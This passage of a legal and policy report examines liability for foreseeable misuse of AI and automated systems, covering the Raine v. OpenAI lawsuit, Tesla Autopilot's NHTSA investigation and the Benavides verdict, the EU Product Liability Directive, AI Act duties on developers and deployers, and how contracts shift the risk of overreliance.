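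The misuse defence is at issue in *Raine v. OpenAI*. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This is the consumer-expectations test, which California courts use alongside the risk-utility test. The family also proposes a safer alternative, based on technology that OpenAI allegedly had for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use for conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports.

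OpenAI replied that Adam Raine's death may have resulted from "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists the rules OpenAI says he broke, including those against using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Carrier Management, the company says the full chat history shows risk factors going back several years, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responds that OpenAI is blaming a boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

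Of the kinds of use OpenAI lists, only "unforeseeable" use would by itself defeat the claim of defective design under the Restatement's approach. A use can be unintended and unauthorized but still predictable, and a company that offers a chatbot to the public can expect some teenagers to use it without asking a parent. Under section 18, standard disclaimers do not bar consumers' claims for personal injury, so terms of use don't resolve the question either. OpenAI's argument about causation is separate and potentially stronger, since a jury could find the chatbot badly designed and still decide that it did not cause the death.

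Shared fault is harder to judge when the user is young or unwell. Steenson describes a Minnesota case in which the state's highest court held that a hospital could not blame a psychiatric patient for a death because the hospital had taken on a duty to prevent it. The court limited its ruling to patients in a locked ward whom staff knew to be at risk. A chatbot company has much less control over its users, but its position is closer to the hospital's if its own software had detected the danger.

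At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated *Raine* with similar California cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 cases in total, which were to wait until a trial judge took over, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13. A federal judge has since refused to halt a related lawsuit in favour of the state proceeding, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately but with the same lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

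Legislators could settle some of these questions before the courts do. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and allow people to sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it would be liable as a developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided that the developers publish technical information about those systems. This protection resembles the learned-intermediary defence but would cover more than claims about warnings.

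Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will lapse in early January 2027. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shared the fault.

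### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. An older product, such as an AI system first sold in 2025, can come under the new rules if it is substantially changed, including by a software update.

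A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the directive's articles, extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Its examples are a machine operator's lapse in concentration and the predictable behaviour of groups such as children. According to the same recital, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

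The family of the child in the hospital would not have to prove that a safer design existed, though evidence that a cheap age check was available would help them. They could ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the system's complexity made the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume it once the family had shown that it was likely.

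The directive treats the fault of the injured person differently from the fault of others. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, as with a driver who watched a film at the wheel. But if the hospital's carelessness contributed to the child's injury, the developer of a defective tool still owes the child full compensation and must try to recover a share from the hospital afterwards. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable, so the laboratory that made the model could face a claim. The laboratory has a defence if the defect lies in the design of the finished tool.

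Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It therefore does not cover a wrongly refused benefit payment. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

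Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If one is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the state might have to compensate people who lost out because of the delay. Even after every country has passed its law, the laws will differ in places. For example, a country may under certain conditions deny developers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

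### Does developer liability make operators careless?

A common objection to holding developers liable is that operators will take less care if someone else pays for their mistakes. In the dosing example, suppose the tool has no age check and the hospital could halve the $500 of expected harm by spending $50 per ward on training. If the developer had to pay for every injury, the hospital would save nothing on compensation by training its nurses.

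The usual reply is that fault can be shared. If a jury would make a hospital that skipped training pay 40% of the loss, skipping it would cost the hospital an expected $200 a year, which is clearly more than the training costs. The developer would expect to pay the other $300, which is more than the $160 cost of an age check. Both then have a reason to act, at least if most injured people sue and win.

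If the developer's share of the liability is small, sharing fault can make developers careless as easily as full developer liability can make operators careless. In *Liriano*, the jury attributed 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the supermarket. A second jury then found Liriano one-third responsible, which left Hobart with about 3% of the total. A dosing-tool developer that expected to pay only 5% of the loss would have little financial reason to add the age check, because doing so would save it only $20 per ward a year.

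Operators also have reasons besides lawsuits to be careful. Micallef risked injuring his hand, and drivers risk their lives. The objection has more force for operators who are not in danger themselves, such as a hospital or a benefits office, and for those with generous insurance. It is a good argument against making developers pay for everything, but the Restatement does not require that, and under the European directive a developer can still seek a contribution from a careless hospital. Dividing the blame is difficult when both sides could have prevented the harm. A Florida jury had to do this in *Benavides v. Tesla* after a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

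## Tesla Autopilot as a test of the concepts

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. Federal investigators studied hundreds of crashes involving Autopilot, and the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* later had to divide the blame for another. The investigation and the lawsuit produced evidence of overreliance, use outside the intended scope and ignored warnings, sometimes on the same journey.

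### A capable system with weak controls

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an inquiry because Teslas using Autopilot had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that the agency upgraded the inquiry in June 2022 to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, to examine whether Autopilot undermined drivers' supervision. NHTSA pointed out at the time that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect in the car, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. If misuse did rule out a defect, a manufacturer could answer almost any complaint about a Level 2 system by showing that the driver had looked away.

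NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes reported by the end of August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. NHTSA did not classify the crashes by type of misuse, so the last column of the table is this report's interpretation.

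| Type of crash | Crashes | Share | Probable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard | 211 | 45% | Overreliance |
| The car left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged Autosteer | 111 | 24% | A slip, perhaps followed by confusion about who was steering |
| The car left a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 | 31% | Use outside the recommended conditions |

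The crashes after inadvertent disengagement fit the idea of misuse least well. A driver who nudges the wheel and switches off Autosteer without noticing has made an error, and a clearer signal that Autosteer is off would help more than a stricter lockout. However, NHTSA found that foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

NHTSA's main conclusion was that Autopilot did a great deal of the driving (it had high "control authority") but had weak controls on how drivers used it. Compared with other makers' systems, it was easy to engage and gave drivers more confidence. But its controls did not do enough to keep them attentive or ensure that they used it properly. NHTSA called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

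The same controls might be adequate for a less capable system, because frequent errors would keep its drivers alert. A manufacturer can narrow the gap by monitoring drivers more strictly or by restricting the system, for example so that it cannot engage on unsuitable roads.

### What the recall changed

Tesla chose mainly to strengthen the monitoring. In December 2023 it filed recall 23V-838, which covered about two million cars running any version of Autosteer released before the remedy. The stated problem was that the system's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and clarify which functions were active.

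Tesla also introduced a seven-day suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive. But the recall did not use the car's location to confine Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for ("geofencing"), according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the main pretrial ruling in *Benavides*. The recall therefore addressed inattention more than use outside the operational design domain.

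When NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to assess whether the remedy worked. It told Tesla it knew of 20 crashes since the recall, 14 of which involved frontal collisions or inadvertent disengagement. The court's summary of the query in June 2025 included no conclusion from NHTSA. Twenty crashes are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show the remedy failed, since no warning system would prevent every crash. NHTSA would need to compare the rate of such crashes per mile before and after the recall to judge whether it worked.

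### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The road is a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road where pedestrians often walk and vehicles stop at the roadside. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee overrode the limit with the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he did this, but the car continued to steer itself.

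McGee then dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes.

Autopilot switched itself off for the rest of a drive when a driver did not respond to several warnings, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot, on average two and a half minutes later. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

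The driver restarted Autopilot with an ordinary control that Tesla let drivers use to end the lockout, so his conduct looks more like misuse than abuse. Tesla could also have easily foreseen the misuse, because its software was recording the strikeouts.

In the owner's manual, Tesla restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads and told drivers not to use it where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. McGee never read the manual, and Tesla let him engage Autosteer on Card Sound Road anyway. The experts in the case used the car's data to argue about how attentive he was, but nobody presented figures on how many strikeouts other owners had, so he may have been an extreme case.

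McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs and that he was responsible for it. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. A person can hold both beliefs, much as a caseworker can accept responsibility for a decision while assuming that the summary is complete.

### What the judge left to the jury

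Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case before trial. In her June 2025 order, she had to decide whether a reasonable jury could find for the victims, not whether Tesla was liable. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because there was no evidence that McGee's car differed from its intended design. She also dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said. The claims about design and warnings went to trial.

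The first alleged design defect was that Autopilot worked outside its design domain. Tesla argued that, under SAE International guidance, drivers of Level 2 cars decide when to use such features. Bloom replied that Tesla did not leave everything to drivers, since Autosteer already would not engage if a seat belt was unfastened or a door was open. The car could also identify the type of road, and one of Tesla's experts had admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads.

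Tesla had also received a warning. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. It says that NHTSA later rejected the recommendation.

Second, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla measured attention badly, by sensing force on the steering wheel. Tesla objected that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so a better check for hands would have made no difference. Bloom thought this supported the plaintiffs, because McGee had a hand on the wheel and still wasn't watching the road. A camera pointed at his face might have detected that.

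Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, also thought that a strikeout should have suspended Autopilot for a week. Tesla replied that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of McGee's later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available on the day of the crash. Bloom called this argument persuasive but left it to the jury. She reasoned that McGee would either have driven more carefully to avoid a suspension or been much more likely to have Autopilot suspended that day.

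Moore's evidence that suspensions change behaviour was thin. He had talked to Tesla owners about them but kept no proper record, and Bloom agreed that this was hardly an "empirical study". She allowed his opinion because an engineer may rely on experience, and because Tesla had since adopted a similar suspension.

The third alleged defect was that the car had detected the obstacles but did not warn McGee or brake. Florida lets plaintiffs prove a design defect by the consumer-expectations test alone, without showing that a safer design existed. That rule helped the plaintiffs considerably here, because they had not identified another car that would have stopped.

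On warnings, Tesla argued that every driver already knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which might be less obvious given the product's name and the claims of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. If the same share of drivers believed this across the two million recalled cars, about 140,000 would be mistaken. A misunderstanding can be foreseeable without being common, though the German result may not apply elsewhere.

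Bloom treated the messages on the car's display as instructions, because they told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel without mentioning that he might kill someone if he didn't. The manual did mention serious injury and death. In Florida, someone who never read a warning usually can't blame an accident on its wording, but the manual was available only on the touchscreen. The jury could therefore consider whether McGee hadn't read it because of its format. This was probably the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case, since Tesla says McGee testified that he had never read the printed manuals for his other cars either.

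Tesla's broadest argument was that McGee alone had caused the crash. Bloom rejected this because an injury can have more than one legal cause, and the defendant's conduct need not be the main one. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, so a jury could find that both McGee and Tesla had contributed substantially to the crash. But Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot.

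### The verdict and Tesla's objections

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, a case in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

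Tesla (2025) then asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Its argument about braking was very strong. In 2019, emergency braking systems reacted to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, not to the side of one parked beyond a junction. Tesla's expert had tested leading cars from that year, and none could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. A car made to brake for objects outside its lane could also brake suddenly for no reason and be hit from behind. Tesla said the obstacles had registered only in a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and could not control the car. Above all, McGee was pressing the accelerator, and few drivers would expect a car to brake while they were doing that.

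Tesla also defended the lack of a geofence by pointing to industry practice. More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only the Cadillac CT6 confined it to certain roads. The CT6 let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so its maker had more reason to restrict where the system worked. Only four cars used cameras to monitor drivers. Tesla argued that if Autopilot was defective, so was almost every car with driver assistance, and that NHTSA had criticised the system only years after the crash.

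This is a serious objection, especially as Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when a product was made. But it treats all hands-on systems as alike. NHTSA criticized Autopilot's controls as too weak for its capabilities, so another maker could have used similar controls on a less capable system without creating the same risk. The NTSB had also made its recommendation before McGee bought his car.

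On causation, Tesla stressed that McGee knew the junction well and had stopped there dozens of times by pressing the brake. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, although the court record indicates that he received almost none for about a minute before the crash. McGee could have dropped a phone and looked down in any car.

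But when McGee pressed the accelerator, he took over only the speed and braking. Autosteer was still keeping the car in its lane, which may have made it seem safe to search the floor. Without steering assistance, he would have had to look up sooner or risk leaving the road. So Autopilot plausibly contributed to the crash, though he might not have looked up in time even without it.

Tesla's complaint that the trial was unfair is relevant mainly to the size of the award. The plaintiffs spent much of the trial accusing Tesla of hiding data from the car. According to Tesla, Bloom had found no bad faith before the trial and later ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs use it to argue that Tesla knew its system was defective. Cummings told the press after the trial that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she was right,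 the $200 million is a poor guide to how severely juries will punish a missing usage control. The verdict also doesn't specify which alleged defect the jury accepted, so it doesn't establish that every Level 2 car needs a geofence.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla said it would appeal. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the company had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

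The appeal was still undecided in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, they asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of makers of advanced driving systems had stalled in committee in March.

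The appeals court could reduce the punitive damages without deciding anything about misuse. A ruling that McGee was the sole cause of the crash would matter much more, because it would suggest that a manufacturer can escape liability for predictable inattention if the driver's own conduct is bad enough.

### Did Autopilot make driving safer overall?

Tesla warned that the verdict would discourage companies from introducing features that save lives. It argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many careful ones. The strength of this argument depends partly on whether Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes, which cannot be determined from the investigation or the lawsuit.

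NHTSA's closing report gives the number of relevant crashes, 467, but not how many miles people drove with Autopilot or how often similar drivers crashed without it. If the same drivers would have had 600 crashes on the same journeys without Autopilot, the system reduced crashes by 133. If they would have had 350, it increased them by 117. NHTSA would have counted 467 crashes in both cases. The true number of crashes is also uncertain, since some never reached the agency and it set others aside for lack of data.

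Comparing Autopilot's crash rate with that of ordinary driving wouldn't settle the matter either. Drivers tend to use it on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and may take over when conditions become difficult. Before the Key Largo crash, Tesla published figures that purported to show its cars were far safer with Autopilot on. The plaintiffs argued that these figures misrepresented the crash rates. A fair comparison would need similar drivers in similar cars on the same kinds of road, and would have to include crashes that happened shortly after Autopilot switched off.

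A system that prevents crashes overall can still have a defect. The relevant comparison for a missing control is between Autopilot with that control and Autopilot without it. In the example with 600 crashes, suppose that a week-long suspension after each strikeout would have reduced the 467 crashes to 400. Autopilot would have prevented 133 crashes, but another 67 would have happened because it lacked that suspension.

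A geofence is harder to assess than better driver monitoring because it takes the system away from careful drivers as well as careless ones. As Tesla argued, confining Autopilot to motorways could increase crashes on rural roads if the system makes careful drivers safer there. Better monitoring leaves the system available to people who supervise it properly, so the case for it depends much less on whether Autopilot makes driving safer overall.

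## How duties are divided between developers and deployers

Tesla designed Autopilot, sold it and collected data from the cars, so the jury in *Benavides* divided the fault between one company and one driver. Most AI systems involve more parties. In the benefits office's case, a laboratory trained the model, a firm built the summarising tool on it, the office deployed the tool, and a caseworker clicks "refuse". Each can prevent only some wrongful refusals.

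### What each party can know and change

| Party | What it can find out | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | How often the model omits or invents facts in tests | The model's training and tone, and the terms for customers |
| Firm that builds the tool | What caseworkers open, search and skip, if the office shares its logs | The screen, default settings, blocked functions and instructions |
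| Benefits office | Workload, staff skills, complaints and appeals | Training, staffing, targets, and whether to use the tool at all |
| Caseworker | What is in this file, and what the claimant says on the phone | One decision at a time |

Those who know about a problem often lack the power to fix it. The developer may see that caseworkers decide claims two minutes after opening a summary, but it can't shorten the queue of claims. The office that deploys the system can hire more staff, but may not realise that its caseworkers check less than those elsewhere. The caseworkers know better than either that nobody reads the files, but they have the least power to change this.

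CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the EU's AI Act suggest. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) adds fine-tuners, who train an existing model further for a narrower job, to developers and deployers.

### The developer's duties under the AI Act

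The Act's main rules on misuse cover only "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems for listed sensitive uses, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Cars are largely outside the high-risk rules because the Act leaves them to vehicle-approval law.

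The firm that makes the benefits tool might argue that it isn't high-risk. Article 6 exempts some systems on the list if they don't materially influence decisions, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A summariser seems to qualify if it comes with instructions for caseworkers to read the file. But once caseworkers stop reading the file, the summary largely determines the outcome of the claim, and the firm could have foreseen that. A firm that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, so an authority can at least ask whether it considered how people would use the tool in practice.

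If the tool is high-risk, the firm must manage the tool's risks throughout its life. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, this includes evaluating the risks of foreseeable misuse. The firm must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls where appropriate for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Guide 51 sets essentially the same order. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the article sets no threshold.

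A provider would find it hard to argue that it must evaluate misuse but need not act on it. The clause on adopting measures does leave a small loophole, because it refers only to risks the provider has identified in intended use, and misuse appears in a separate clause. But a later paragraph also requires providers to reduce the risks they have evaluated, and *Recital 65* expects them to mitigate foreseeable misuse.

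Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The firm therefore isn't responsible for the length of the office's queue. But it must consider the setting in which people will probably use the tool. It can design the tool for busy caseworkers or tell the office how many minutes a proper check takes.

Recital 65 adds that providers should not have to give a system additional training to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so. This spares providers from retraining a model for every strange use. It works less well for overreliance, because a model's overconfident or agreeable tone comes partly from its training.

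Article 13 requires instructions to describe foreseeable misuse that may create risks. The firm must therefore mention bulk searches for fraud suspects, even if it fears that this will encourage managers to try them. Deployers must follow the instructions, so the firm's wording helps determine its customers' legal duties. Telling customers to "read every file in full", when the firm knows that no office has the staff to do so, would shift the blame to them without making claimants safer. It would also fit badly with the firm's duty to consider customers' likely circumstances.

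Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the developer must design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively, including under foreseeable misuse. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The developer can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

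Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch in the duties, because the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to stay aware of the bias, while the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment that help cause it. They fear that providers will simply tell people that automation bias exists. The evidence on warnings supports their argument that the law should require measures that reduce the bias.

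Laux and Ruschemeier also point to the opposite danger. A provider could show its compliance by encouraging people to doubt the system too much, and rejecting sound output would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about. Enforcement will be difficult either way, because one wrong decision doesn't prove bias, and for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer.

### The deployer's duties, and what happens after sale

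Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the office to take measures to ensure that staff follow the tool's instructions. The office must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the tool, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The article doesn't mention time, but support would mean little to a caseworker with forty claims a day unless it included time to read them.

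The rules are stricter for police who use face recognition to identify someone from recorded images. They may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the match, and they must document each use in the police file. Police might get round the first rule with a tainted photo line-up, like those in the American cases. The documentation rule may help more, since it would let a judge or defence lawyer find out where a name came from.

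Article 26's reporting requirements for deployers have a weakness. The office must suspend the tool and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the tool *according to the instructions* may create a serious enough risk. This duty doesn't clearly apply if the danger comes from caseworkers ignoring the instructions. The office must still report serious incidents and, as part of its monitoring, inform the provider "where relevant", but an office embarrassed by how its caseworkers use the tool could read "where relevant" narrowly.

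Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data about the system's performance after sale. Some of these data may come from deployers, but the article gives the provider no clear right to read a deployer's logs. A deployer that withholds its logs can therefore keep the provider from seeing the misuse it is supposed to look for.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer also becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose the firm had validly relied on the exemption for preparatory work, and the office then used the tool to rank claimants for investigation and cut off their benefits. The office would probably take on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. If the tool was high-risk from the start, this rule wouldn't apply, and the office might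 only have breached its duty to follow the instructions.

The original provider must normally help the new one by supplying documentation, technical access and information about known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It seems fair not to make a developer support a use it has rejected, but the exception means that a developer who foresaw a dangerous use and forbade it in one sentence of the contract may withhold information about faults that only it knows about. A narrower exception would still require the developer to disclose those faults.

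### What applies now

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which amended the AI Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Staff training in AI ("AI literacy") and the original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
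| Most other rules, including telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9, 13, 14, 25 and 26, for sensitive uses such as benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify those systems don't apply until December 2027. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2027.

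A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The benefits office could therefore use its current tool for more than three years without most of these protections.

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. It is reasonable to wait for standards before certifying products against them, but this argument is much weaker for the deployer's duties, because an office doesn't need a technical standard to give its caseworkers time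 to read.

The European Union also weakened the one relevant duty that already covered every deployer acting professionally. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to help staff develop it, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The gap for general-purpose models

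Under the EU AI Act, a laboratory that develops an underlying model must document it for the authorities and for firms that build on it, publish a summary of its training data, and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from those models' capabilities. These duties do not require a laboratory to work out how caseworkers will misuse a benefits tool, because the Act defines foreseeable misuse in terms of a system's intended purpose.

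The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these developers, published in July 2025, does little to fill the gap. Its safety chapter specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Honest overreliance isn't one of these risks, but the Code treats the level of human oversight as a possible contributor to systemic risk and asks developers to consider other large-scale risks, such as those to public health. A developer might therefore have to examine overreliance by millions of patients, but probably not by the staff of one office. According to the European Parliament, following the Code doesn't give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that harmonised standards give.

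A laboratory's own chatbot is a system as well as a model, but if it isn't high-risk, Article 9 doesn't apply to it. The person using it may have no duties either, because the Act's duties for deployers don't cover purely personal use. If a patient relies on a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose, the Act may not have specifically required anyone to plan for that.

The Omnibus narrows the gap in two places. Article 25 already required outside suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and help they would give. It now expressly covers suppliers of AI models. Makers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The laboratory would therefore have to tell the firm behind a high-risk benefits tool enough about its model for the firm to comply.

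The other change is the new ban on certain sexual images. It can apply to the provider of a system made for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks safeguards that are reasonable in light of foreseeable misuse. According to the recitals, providers that keep control of a system, for example through a website, should do more than those that have released it openly. Most people who make such images are abusing the system, so the ban doesn't help with overreliance. But it shows that lawmakers can require providers of general-purpose systems to plan for misuse when the law names the harm.

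### Medical devices in the United States

American law on medical devices assigns most duties to manufacturers. The FDA expects them to test critical tasks with representative users. Manufacturers must generally report a death or serious injury within 30 days of learning that their device may have contributed to it, even if the cause was user error. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

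This reporting duty is clearer than Article 26 because it doesn't depend on whether staff followed the instructions. But the FDA has much less say over how a hospital organises oversight than European regulators will have. Federal law also protects a doctor's freedom to use a lawfully marketed device for a purpose its maker did not intend.

In 2016 Congress excluded some advisory software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the software's maker doesn't intend them to rely primarily on it. Like the AI Act's exemption for preparatory work, this exclusion is based on the assumption that a competent person makes the decision. Overreliance undermines that assumption. A regulator could reasonably ask developers for evidence that professionals do review the basis for recommendations,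 as well as proof that they can.

### What laboratories accept and what they pass on

Contracts allocate much of the responsibility where the law leaves gaps. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including essential government services, without human review. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review AI output in fields such as law and healthcare, but since a 2025 revision this requirement has applied only to consumer products. It would probably not cover a tool for benefits staff.

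The companies' terms also make customers responsible for checking that output is accurate enough for their purpose, and limit what the company will pay if it isn't. But both companies promise to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. This makes sense, since the company chose the training data and its customers can't inspect them. By the same reasoning, an AI company should bear more of the risk from a fault that only its own tests could reveal.

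Developers accept some responsibility for overreliance. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to avoid flattery and to express uncertainty where it matters. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on it. These commitments address a cause of overreliance that customers can do little to change. But the companies can rewrite them at any time, and a customer would probably struggle to enforce them in court.

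A contract that requires human review passes the risk of overreliance to the people most exposed to it. The developer can't see whether caseworkers read the files, and the deployer can comply on paper even if they click approve without reading them. The requirement would be more useful if it made the deployer measure how often reviewers correct the tool.

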